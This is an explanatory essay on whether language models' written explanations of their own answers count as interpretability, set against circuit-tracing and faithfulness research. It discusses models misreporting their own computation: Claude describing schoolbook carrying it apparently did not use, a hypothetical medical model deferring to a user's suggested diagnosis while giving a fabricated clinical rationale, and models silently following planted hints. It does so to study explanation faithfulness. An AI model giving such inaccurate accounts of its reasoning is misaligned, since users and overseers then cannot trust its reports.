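# Can natural language explanations count as interpretability?

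## How a language model computes an answer and how it describes that computation

Interpretability research aims to help people understand why an AI model does what it does. Most researchers in the field study the numbers inside a model by looking for patterns in them, changing some of them and observing what happens to the output. A rival proposal is to have the model explain itself in ordinary sentences, or to train a second model to explain it. This appeals largely because sentences are easy to produce and anyone can read them. It is harder to tell whether the sentences convey anything true about the numbers, and doing so requires some idea of what the numbers are.

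### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and produces new tokens one at a time. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the result at that position alone, using many simple units called neurons. Each block adds its output to the list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ, where rᵢ is the list after layer i, and aᵢ and mᵢ are the outputs of that layer's attention block and MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from those with high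 scores. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the computation to produce the next one.

A language model's parameters are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has about eight billion of them. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text, so it changes with every input. An explanation of why a model gave a particular answer is ultimately a claim about which activations led to that answer and how.

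Developers start with random parameter values and adjust them over an enormous body of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting model continues documents. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) illustrates this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model released in October 2024 and long since superseded. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "pickleball", which was a guess. When the researchers put the question in a user's message to an assistant, the model output an apology and a statement that it could find no record of such a person.

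The second behaviour comes from further training. Developers train the model on example dialogues, then have people compare its answers, and adjust its parameters to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. A reward model trained to predict the ratings often does most of the scoring. The steps vary between models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies Olmo-3, whose developers published a copy from each stage: first example dialogues, then preferences supplied largely by another model acting as judge, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

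After this training, a model will answer questions about nearly anything, including itself. It processes "How did you get that?" through the same layers as any other question, and its reply is again a likely continuation, shaped by what people write in similar contexts and by what raters liked. None of these training stages requires anyone to compare the reply with the activations that produced the original answer.

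### Looking inside: the capital of the state containing Dallas

Reading activations directly is hard, partly because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or rhyming words. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had worked out the state first or had memorised the sentence.

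The researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram in which each node is a feature active on the prompt and each arrow shows how strongly one feature influenced another feature or the output. They pruned the graph to its most influential parts and grouped related features by hand. The result suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which, together with features for saying a capital, promoted "Austin". An arrow also ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut was operating alongside this two-step route.

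A graph of this kind is a hypothesis. An intervention tests it by changing an input or internal state to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for capitals, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most telling test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, turned the Texas features down and the California features up, and the model answered "Sacramento". This would not have happened if the model had just memorised the sentence. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that the strictest definition of mechanistic interpretability covers only work of this type, which establishes causes at the level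 of a model's intermediate representations, so finding that an activation tends to occur alongside talk of Texas would not qualify.

The features in the graph belong to a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, not to the model itself. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the substitute in detail. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLPs using up to 30 million features, of which only a couple of hundred are active on any one token. They named features by reading samples of text on which each was active. The substitute reuses Haiku's attention patterns, so the graph cannot show why Haiku attended where it did. Even the largest version for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, and the graphs represent the discrepancy as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret.

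This matters because two machines can give the same outputs by different internal steps. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare the substitute to a model organism in biology, which researchers study because it is manageable and they assume it resembles their real subject. They also explain why the Dallas result is still reasonably credible. The features that the researchers manipulated came from the substitute, but "Sacramento" came from Claude itself, and a badly mistaken graph would tend to predict effects that never appear in the original. This reassurance weakens as the distance between cause and effect grows, because Ameisen and colleagues found that the same change made in the substitute and in the original had similar effects one layer later but increasingly different effects in the layers after that.

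Better evidence has since come from work that does not use a substitute model. Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of question directly through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without using learned features. They found small sets of neurons that encode steps such as the move from a city to its state, and could change the model's output by steering them. Although they studied a different model, their result makes it less likely that the intermediate step is an artefact of the tool. Lindsey and colleagues report that the tool gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples from those successes.

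### Adding 36 and 59

The same researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing anything down. For 36 + 59, the graph showed routes running in parallel. In one, which approximated the sum, features for adding something near 57 fed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn fed a feature for a sum near 92. Another route dealt only with last digits. It included what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which promoted answers ending in 5. The routes then combined to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

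Interventions largely supported this. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently output 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same logic would predict 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact figures. Suppressing the approximate features disrupted the estimate of the sum but didn't affect the last-digit route.

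The lookup feature was also active in text that wasn't an arithmetic exercise. One example was a reference to a paper in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of publication is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, so it must end in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the feature seems to do arithmetic wherever it is needed.

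Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the sum in one word and, when it answered 95, asked briefly how it had got that. The reply described the method taught in school: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens and the carried 1 to get 9. In case the model had worked differently in this dialogue, they drew a graph for the 95 there too, and found the same features as before. They report nothing in the graph that corresponds to a carried 1, and the rough estimate does the job that carrying does on paper.

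Their explanation is that the model acquired the two abilities in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but its method of doing sums developed through repeated adjustment of its parameters, without anyone prescribing it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, adds that the model has to develop its own strategies for adding "in its head" because the text offers no hints about how to do it.

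*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the reply as incomplete because it leaves out the lookup features, and classes failures of this type as "lossy, not false". That seems generous, because although the part about 6 and 9 matches something in the graph, the reply also includes carrying the 1, a step that the researchers did not find.

They might have missed it, though, and the internal account is less settled than the diagram suggests. In their section of *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen note that other methods find numbers arranged along a helix and addition done by trigonometry, a structure that the substitute may break up into separate lookup features. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports largely independent circuits for each digit position, with carries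 probably handled elsewhere, which is much closer to the schoolbook method. Dalton could read the carry off Olmo-3's activations with a simple classifier but could not show that the model used it. When he tried to flip the carry in 64 test pairs of problems, one method produced the expected answer at most 12.5 percent of the time, and another never did. None of these findings makes the model's reply a reliable report of its computation. A model that did add column by column would presumably have written the same sentence, because people usually explain addition that way.

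### Three kinds of text

Barez and colleagues discuss the reply as chain of thought, but it came after the answer, and that order affects what could make such a text true. People offer three kinds of text as explanations, and each kind is based on different material.

The reply about carrying the 1 is a self-explanation, which is text a model generates to explain its own answer when someone asks. The model generates it from the transcript so far, which contains the question, the 95 and the request to explain. Attention lets the model draw on activations computed at earlier tokens, so traces of the original computation may be available. But the model may not use them, and a reader cannot tell from the reply whether it did.

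A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter step by step, a model typically writes that the third side squared is 25 + 144 = 169, so the side is 13 and the perimeter is 30. Each written step becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the text can be part of the computation as well as a description of it. Dalton tested this by giving reasoning written by one version of Olmo-3 to the other versions. Reasoning from the version that had been through reinforcement learning led to more correct answers whichever version received it. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had written out its carrying before answering, it could have used the carried 1 from the text, and the explanation that misdescribed its mental arithmetic might have been accurate. It might also have computed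 the answer through the same parallel routes as before, without using the written steps.

The third kind comes from a verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one. As Šekrst and Geld describe it, a copy of the original model receives a single activation, a list of numbers, where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes four or five short fragments about it. Training rewards descriptions from which another network can rebuild the activation. The verbalizer gets no information about the user's question except through that activation. It can work on any token, including the equals sign in 36 + 59 =, before the original model has answered 95. Its input is therefore closer to the computation than a self-explanation's, but its words still come from a language model that learned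 how such descriptions ought to sound.

The reply about carrying the 1 was clear and its arithmetic was correct, so a reader without the graph would have had no reason to doubt it. Researchers needed a substitute network with millions of features and a series of interventions to find that the model had probably reached 95 another way. If a written explanation is to replace that kind of work, what must be true of it for a reader to learn how the model reached its answer?

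## The argument that models can talk for themselves

People who favour written explanations seldom lay out their case step by step. Their papers and posts together support an argument with four premises:

1. Interpretability aims to give people an understanding of a model.
2. People cannot read parameters or activations at the scale of current models.
3. Ordinary language can express what people need to know, at any level of detail and in dialogue.
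4. Models can produce text that tracks what drives their behaviour.

Text of that kind, they conclude, can count as interpretability.

Premises 1 and 3 support offering readers explanations in sentences. Premise 2 gives a reason to want such explanations, since people wouldn't need to ask a model about itself if eight billion parameters were easy to read. Only premise 4 connects the sentences to the model, and that connection was probably missing from Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply about carrying the 1.

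### Written reasons before chatbots

The idea is older than conversational models. *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) traces it to 1980s research on expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by specialists. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) was a large early attempt with neural networks. The researchers took 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and paid crowd workers to explain each label in writing. For the pair "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and "A man is touching a truck", the worker explained that leaning over the truck implies touching it. The researchers preferred free text to a formal notation because users could read it and annotators could write it without learning anything new.

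They then trained networks to produce explanations as well as labels. One network chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. The researchers read its output for the first hundred test pairs and, giving partial credit, judged 34.68 percent of the explanations correct where the label was right. In another design, one network wrote an explanation first, and a second network chose the label from that explanation alone. The best version reached 64.27 percent, but label accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

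"Correct" here meant that the explanation gave a good reason for the label, whether or not the network had used it. Earlier research had found that a network could pick the right label 67 percent of the time from the second sentence alone, partly because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A crowd worker was unlikely to write "because it contains the word 'sleeping'", so a network that relied on this cue would have learned to give a different reason, like the ones crowd workers did write.

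Camburu and colleagues tested how far such cues could carry an explanation. A network that saw only the second sentence produced about 7 correct explanations in a hundred, while a similar network got 66 labels in a hundred right. Good explanations evidently require more information than good labels, but this doesn't show which information a label came from. The reversed design does better on this point because the second network sees only the text the first network wrote, though it still doesn't explain why the first network wrote that text.

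### From highlighted words to conversation

Large language models can produce explanations on request, without a special dataset of them. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, argue that this lets researchers present people with larger and more complex patterns than before. Older techniques often relied on displays such as saliency maps, which highlight the words or pixels that mattered most to a prediction but leave the viewer to work out why. A user can instead ask a language model "Why didn't you answer with (A)?" and get a reply to that question. A revised version of the paper, *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, adds that the user can choose the level of detail by asking for either the broad reasoning behind an answer or the specific words in the question that influenced it.

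Singh and colleagues also cite interviews in which physicians, policymakers and other decision-makers strongly preferred explanations given as a dialogue. The interviews are evidence of what people like, and Singh and colleagues doubt that people's ratings of explanations are very useful. They put hallucination, meaning incorrect or baseless explanations, first among the challenges.

Part of the argument concerns a different task, using a language model to explain a dataset. If a model summarises a hospital's records, an analyst can check the summary against the records, regardless of how the model produced it. Someone who asks a model to explain its own diagnosis has no comparable record to check the explanation against.

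In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue for interpretability through dialogue. They define agentic interpretability as any method that "proactively assists human understanding in a multi-turn interactive process" by building a picture of what the user knows, so that the user can better understand the model. They compare such a model to a teacher who wants to teach well and judges success by what the student understands. The model would offer clarifications without being asked and adapt them to the user's confusions. They contrast this with "inspective" interpretability, in which researchers open the model up and study its parts.

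The examples are hypothetical. In one, researchers talk to a model while they switch off some of its internal connections or amplify some of its activations, and ask it to explain what has changed. This is similar to how neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A model trying to deceive the researchers would have to keep its explanations consistent with what they could see inside it.

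Kim and colleagues also concede that models "do not know why they behave as they do", which is in tension with premise 4. They liken models to native speakers who speak fluently but cannot teach the rules of their grammar. They suggest that a person and a model can find out together, with the person posing hypothetical inputs and asking what the model would output. They would judge the result by whether the person becomes better at predicting or improving the model. This is a weaker requirement than premise 4, because people can predict behavior without knowing its cause, as when a driver learns exactly when an old car will stall without anyone knowing what is wrong with the engine.

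Belinda Li, a language-model researcher at MIT, argues in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026) that the main technology behind ChatGPT had existed for years before a general-purpose chat window brought it to the public. Interpretability tools have improved too, but ordinary users never see them, and they mostly work on models far smaller than those in commercial use. Li wants explanations that are scalable, general and accessible, and that come from the model people are already using. (The post's header gives the date as February 2024, but its citation entry gives February 2026, which fits the research it discusses.)

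Li's example is a model that helps with medical diagnosis and predicts that a patient has acid reflux. A doctor who wants to know why the model predicted this could call in a specialist with interpretability tools or simply ask the model. Li accepts that current models will answer, and that many studies have found no guarantee that the answer reflects how the model made its decision. She therefore proposes training models so that their statements about themselves match their internals and behaviour. If the model tends to adopt whatever diagnosis the user suggests, even against the clinical evidence, then after successful training it should output something like "My diagnosis is being influenced by the user's suggested answer."

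That sentence would be very useful to the doctor, who would know to discount the diagnosis. It would also be easy to check by removing the suggestion and asking again. Li's claim about generality is more speculative. She hopes that a model trained on several kinds of self-explanation will combine them to answer questions that were not in its training data, as language models have done with other skills, but she describes the evidence so far as early and limited to narrow tasks.

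### Replacement, complement or interface

If text can count as interpretability, it might replace the inspection of activations, complement it or serve as an interface to it. These three claims differ greatly in strength.

Almost nobody defends replacement outright, though Elton comes closest. He argues that neural networks work by interpolating between enormous numbers of training examples, so any short set of rules misdescribes them, and that the human brain probably contains components just as opaque. People still trust one another, he argues, partly because they can explain their decisions in terms that make sense to others. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, credit him with proposing what they call the self-explaining model paradigm, in which a model outputs a prediction and an explanation of it. The route that Lindsey and colleagues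 found from Dallas through Texas to "Austin" is hard to reconcile with Elton's stronger claims about networks, but his comparison with human trust does not depend on those claims.

Elton adds a condition, though. Trust between people requires a belief that the speaker is not lying and that the explanation corresponds to what went on in the speaker's brain. He applies the same standard to networks that classify nodules in lung scans. These networks output a diagnosis along with scores for visual attributes such as texture and sphericity, and their developers presented the scores as explaining the diagnosis because both come from the same early layers. Elton objects that they offered no evidence of any such relation. He proposes to measure it with the formula

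R(Aⱼ) = Σᵢ MI(Lᵢ, D) · MI(Lᵢ, Aⱼ)

where D is the diagnosis, Aⱼ is one attribute, and Lᵢ is the i-th number in the layer where the two branches of the network part. MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is high when the same numbers carry information about both the diagnosis and the attribute.

A high score would not prove that the network used the attribute. If round nodules tend to be harmless, activations that carry information about roundness will also carry information about the diagnosis, whether or not the network uses it. Only an intervention can show whether it does. Still, the proposal shows that even Elton would have someone look at the activations before anyone relied on the explanation.

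In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) suggest that if models can acquire knowledge of themselves from their internal states, then "we could simply ask the model" about its beliefs and goals instead of painstakingly analysing its workings. The proposal depends on whether models can acquire such knowledge.

The view that text complements inspection is much more common. Kim and colleagues say their approach builds on inspective methods without devaluing them. They accept that conversation may miss important behaviours and recommend inspection for high-stakes uses and for models that may be deceptive. Africa (2026), in *Using an LLM to explain itself, and the limitations of such methods*, is enthusiastic about follow-up questions and explanations that improve as models do. He summarises the faithfulness debate as concluding that such text can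 help generate hypotheses but can't yet support a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

Li wants the model to be "the interface to its own internals". Researchers would still inspect the model, and users would receive the results as sentences. She says her programme is not meant to replace other kinds of interpretability completely, and she relies on tools that study mechanisms to provide the training signal and test the outcome. The natural-language interface that Singh and colleagues list as their first opportunity is a similar idea, though they are less definite about what should lie behind it. Such an interface has to describe the model's internals accurately, and being easy to read does not make it accurate.

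### Whether people still have to do the reading

Premise 2 holds for unaided people. Singh and colleagues point out that no human could feasibly inspect, or even comprehend, the individual units of models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. But researchers can get help from language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the shortage of labour the most pressing challenge in interpretability and describes the usual response, which is to have language models propose and test descriptions of what millions of features stand for.

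AI agents can also take over some of the experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), a researcher specifies a task and the circuit to study, meaning the set of internal components that carry out the task. The agent then examines the components one at a time, designing and running experiments as needed. Its explanations seemed to agree with those of human experts, but a closer look revealed deeper problems in how to evaluate such a system. So far, automation has advanced faster than researchers' ability to judge its results. Li also argues that an agent is only as efficient as its tools, so automation often just passes the search from a person to a machine.

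Not every question requires a full reading, either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that simpler methods may replace an analysis of mechanisms in some cases. One such method is a probe, a small classifier that detects whether activations carry a given piece of information, as Dalton's test did for the carried digit. A hospital could train a probe to learn whether a diagnostic model's activations carry information about a patient's sex, and ignore nearly everything else. It would need an intervention to find out whether the model used that information.

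All this weakens premise 2 as a reason to give up on inspection, but the difficulty behind the premise remains, because people also need a description of the model that is short enough to think with. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers already have the exact computation of any network they can run, and nobody regards this as understanding it. Biologists mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and that was not enough to understand the worm either. An agent that traced every circuit in a model would still have to tell someone what it had found, presumably in words.

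On this view, the scale of models is a better argument for using natural language as an interface to other interpretability methods than as a replacement for them. The agent's explanations would come with experiments that other researchers could repeat, which a chatbot's explanation of its own answer lacks.

### Concepts without words

Whether language can express what a model has learned is a separate question. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert observers with move 37 of a game against the champion Lee Sedol, which it went on to win. The program may have recognised a pattern that human players had never thought of and so had no word for.

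The best evidence for such concepts comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself without any human games. They searched its activations for patterns that accounted for its choice of plan, and kept those that carried information missing from human games and helped another AI agent to play. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated each concept, together with AlphaZero's moves. All four became better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose in such positions.

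There were only four players, but they were among the best in the world. They learned from examples, and the researchers deliberately avoided having to put the concepts into words. In one position, most players would capture with the rook and continue their attack on the king's side of the board, whereas AlphaZero moves its queen to regroup the pieces on the other side. That description of the move is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain when else the same plan would work, which the grandmasters had to learn.

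Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps only at length. But they argue that a long description is a poor substitute for a word. If speakers had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, for example, they would struggle to form more complex concepts such as "houseboat". This claim is weaker than the one in their title, and it is compatible with premise 3 as a statement of what language can do in principle. In practice, they favour coining new words for machine concepts and teaching them to people.

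An experiment with such invented words found a more troubling problem. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They adjusted only the numbers that represent the word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until asking for the kind of answer it described produced single-sentence replies. When they then asked the model for synonyms of the word, one of its suggestions was "lack".

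Although this looked like a mistake, the researchers tested it by ending their questions with "Give me a lack answer", and the average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on models.

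The same method of replacing an invented word with a description gave more encouraging results elsewhere. Across seven invented words, the model's longer descriptions closed an average of 83 percent of the gap between its normal behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples, compared with 92 percent for the words themselves. For a word that made the model overuse "like", the description closed only 32 percent. Nobody had trained the model on descriptions of these words, so the results give some support to premise 4, in a small model and for simple habits of style and content.

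"Lack" passes the same test because it has a real effect on the behaviour it is supposed to describe, but a person who read that the model was giving "lack answers" would never guess that they were short. Premise 3 therefore requires both a large enough vocabulary and a reader who understands the words in the sense in which they affect the model. The reader can't tell from the fluency of the English whether the two senses differ.

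The promise of explanations at any level of detail also needs qualifying. Li imagines a model that could tell an expert which neuron in which layer had contributed to an answer and give everyone else a summary. Both explanations would be in English, but the precise one would be useless to most people and the summary would have to leave things out. Africa calls language "coarse, low-bandwidth" and sees no reason to expect internal states to break down neatly into phrases. How much this matters depends on the question. A yes or no would be enough to tell someone whether the user's suggestion changed the acid-reflux diagnosis, because the question is already in human terms. But a doctor who asked what the model had noticed in a scan that no radiologist had ever noticed might get no useful answer.

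Premises 1 and 4 need more discussion. Few would deny that interpretability is for people, and Madsen and colleagues define it as the ability to explain a model in terms humans understand. But researchers disagree about what else an explanation must do. Madsen and colleagues doubt premise 4 because training on people's judgements favours convincing explanations, whether or not they describe the model accurately.

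## What an explanation must do to count as interpretability

Four explanations show where the main definitions of interpretability differ.

Suppose Li's medical model diagnoses acid reflux only because the user suggested it. When the doctor asks why, the model might write a fluent paragraph about the patient's burning pain after meals, which played no part in the diagnosis. It might instead write "I followed the user's suggestion", which is true but vague because it leaves out how the suggestion outweighed the clinical evidence. Researchers might also produce a circuit diagram in which every arrow is correct, but with a hundred thousand parts, too many for anyone to follow.

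The other explanation is Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply that it carried the 1. Column addition gives the right sum for any two numbers, so the reply predicts the model's answers wherever the model adds correctly. But suppose the researchers were right that the model doesn't carry.

### Transparency and explanation after the fact

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He found that they used the word for both transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which gives people useful information about a model's decisions, often without showing how the model reached them.

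Lipton describes three forms of transparency. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person could take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. (Other researchers use the word for how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers.) A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one step of a decision tree picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether someone can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

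The unreadable diagram fails the strictest test even if it is accurate. Lipton points out that a long enough list of simple rules can be less transparent than a small neural network. If every part of the diagram had a clear label, it would at best show that the model was decomposable.

Lipton classifies written explanations as post-hoc. In one of Lipton's examples, which resembles a verbalizer, Krening and colleagues trained one model to choose actions and another to turn the first model's internal state into sentences, using explanations from human players. Lipton warned that such sentences might seem plausible without faithfully describing the model's decisions.

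Lipton doesn't dismiss post-hoc explanation, which is the only kind that people can offer for their own decisions. People may decide by one process and explain by another. But he wants researchers who offer post-hoc explanations to state an objective and show that the explanations meet it. "I followed the user's suggestion" could meet the objective of helping a doctor judge when to discount a diagnosis. The paragraph about burning pain could only meet an objective such as reassuring the patient, and Lipton warns against explanations designed to placate people.

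### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

For researchers who want to explain how a network works, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter definition. An explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

- Model-level: it explains the network itself and not the larger system of prompts, tools and repeated sampling around it.
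- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient idealisations.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the process from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. A correlation, a purpose or a general law is not enough.
- Falsifiable: some experiment could show that it is wrong.

A reply such as "I considered all the evidence carefully" would probably fail the last condition, because hardly any result could contradict it. The paragraph about burning pain is falsifiable, since someone could delete the pain from the patient's notes and see whether the diagnosis changed, but this test would refute it. "I followed the user's suggestion" would pass a similar test, but it leaves out most of how the suggestion led to the diagnosis.

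The model-level condition has the odd effect that even a perfectly accurate chain of thought would fall outside mechanistic interpretability, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi class reading one as system-level explanation. They accept that this boundary is a matter of history, and that a new field could form around system-level explanations. They also concede that people deal with whole systems, and that an account of the network alone may not explain how those systems behave.

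The reply about carrying the 1 fails for a different reason: it matches the model's outputs but not its intermediate states. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call matching the outputs behavioural faithfulness. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate states in the explanation to match the model's activations, layer by layer.

They explain this difference using three levels of description from David Marr, who studied vision. The computational level describes what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes how the physical machinery implements them. The reply about carrying is right at the computational level, because the model does add the numbers, but wrong at the algorithmic level. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026)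 similarly holds that the function from inputs to outputs is enough to describe what a model does, but that interpretability requires understanding the underlying process.

None of the four conditions requires an explanation to be readable, so the unreadable diagram meets them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi might not welcome this result, since they describe explanations as a means of understanding. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explicitly excludes the diagram by defining mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". The four conditions also don't restrict who writes the explanation, so a model's account of what its own layers did would qualify as readily as a researcher's if it were accurate and had no gaps.

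### Beliefs, goals and purposes

An account of a system's mechanisms can leave out what people most want to know about it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues for describing AI systems through propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining, wanting it to rain, or giving rain a probability of one half. People routinely explain one another this way.

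Chalmers argues that finding out which concepts are active inside a model isn't enough. If the concepts for killing and for humans are both active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The model's attitude to a proposition also matters as much as the proposition itself. A system that believes a certain group is often refused loans is very different from one whose goal is to refuse that group loans.

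He proposes a challenge called thought logging, in which a second system would use computational facts about a model to list the model's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80 percent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. The states need only be belief-like and goal-like, so the project doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds. In this loose sense, even a thermostat can represent a temperature of 60 degrees and aim for 70.

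Such a log could include the entry "I followed the user's suggestion", because Chalmers wants it to give reasons for attitudes where possible and treats the mechanism as a separate addition. The paragraph about burning pain and the judgement that a 1 must be carried would both be false entries. Someone could compile a log from the unreadable diagram, but only with a theory of which activations amount to which attitudes, and Chalmers says that no complete theory exists. A chain of thought is already in sentences, but he considers it a poor log at present because it often misstates the model's reasons and probably omits important attitudes.

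Other researchers care less about the kind of explanation than about what people can do with it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) supports a pragmatic view of explanations as useful models for prediction, manipulation and control. It contrasts this with the realist hope of discovering the one true algorithm behind a network's behaviour. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a pragmatist treats two theories as equivalent if they yield identical predictions and interventions. It also warns that pragmatism can become "an excuse for vagueness" if researchers claim success on easy tasks and avoid harder ones.

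The reply about carrying the 1 shows why interventions belong in that standard. If the model really carried a 1, researchers could remove it and the answer would fall from 95 to 85, but there is no carried 1 to remove. The reply is adequate for a user who wants to predict the model's sums, but it would mislead an engineer trying to repair its arithmetic. Similarly, "I followed the user's suggestion" is more useful to the doctor than to an engineer who has to stop the model from deferring to users.

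### Faithfulness

A false explanation can be useful, so researchers need a separate term for accuracy. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights words to explain a model's answers. It highlights random meaningful words when an answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the sensible-looking highlights more convincing, so they trust the correct answers more often and do better at their task. Yet the highlights don't show which words influenced the model's answers.

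Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep both users' performance and human approval out of tests of faithfulness. They reject approval on the grounds that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also found that many existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They don't judge whether this assumption is true, but addition provides a counterexample. A model that carries the 1 and a model that combines a rough estimate with a last digit can both get the same sum, such as 95.

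An explanation that simplifies a computation loses information, so it will diverge from the computation on some inputs, and a critic who demands perfection can nearly always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, and that researchers should work out when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. This may depend on the model, the task and even the particular input. For example, a method might explain a model faithfully enough when the model judges whether film reviews are positive, but not when it answers questions.

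Barez and colleagues set out four requirements for a faithful chain of thought:

- Causal relevance: each step matters to the answer. If someone replaces a step with its negation and the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from something unstated.
- Completeness: the chain includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
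- Soundness: the reasoning meets the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

They illustrate causal dependence with the triangle whose perimeter is 30 cm. If someone adds a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model changes its answer to 32 without mentioning the hint, then the written steps are not the real reason for the answer.

Soundness seems out of place in this list. Barez and colleagues call the four requirements jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model may itself reason badly. The medical model did reason badly, and "I followed the user's suggestion" is an accurate report of its reasoning. The false paragraph about burning pain contains much better medicine, so a doctor who checked only for sound reasoning would prefer it to the true explanation.

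The tests for relevance and dependence also need adapting for self-explanations. Editing a chain of thought can change the answer that follows it, but the diagnosis already exists when the doctor asks for reasons, so editing the explanation can't change it. To test the explanation, the doctor has to change the factor it cites, in this case the user's suggestion, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

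### Causal abstraction

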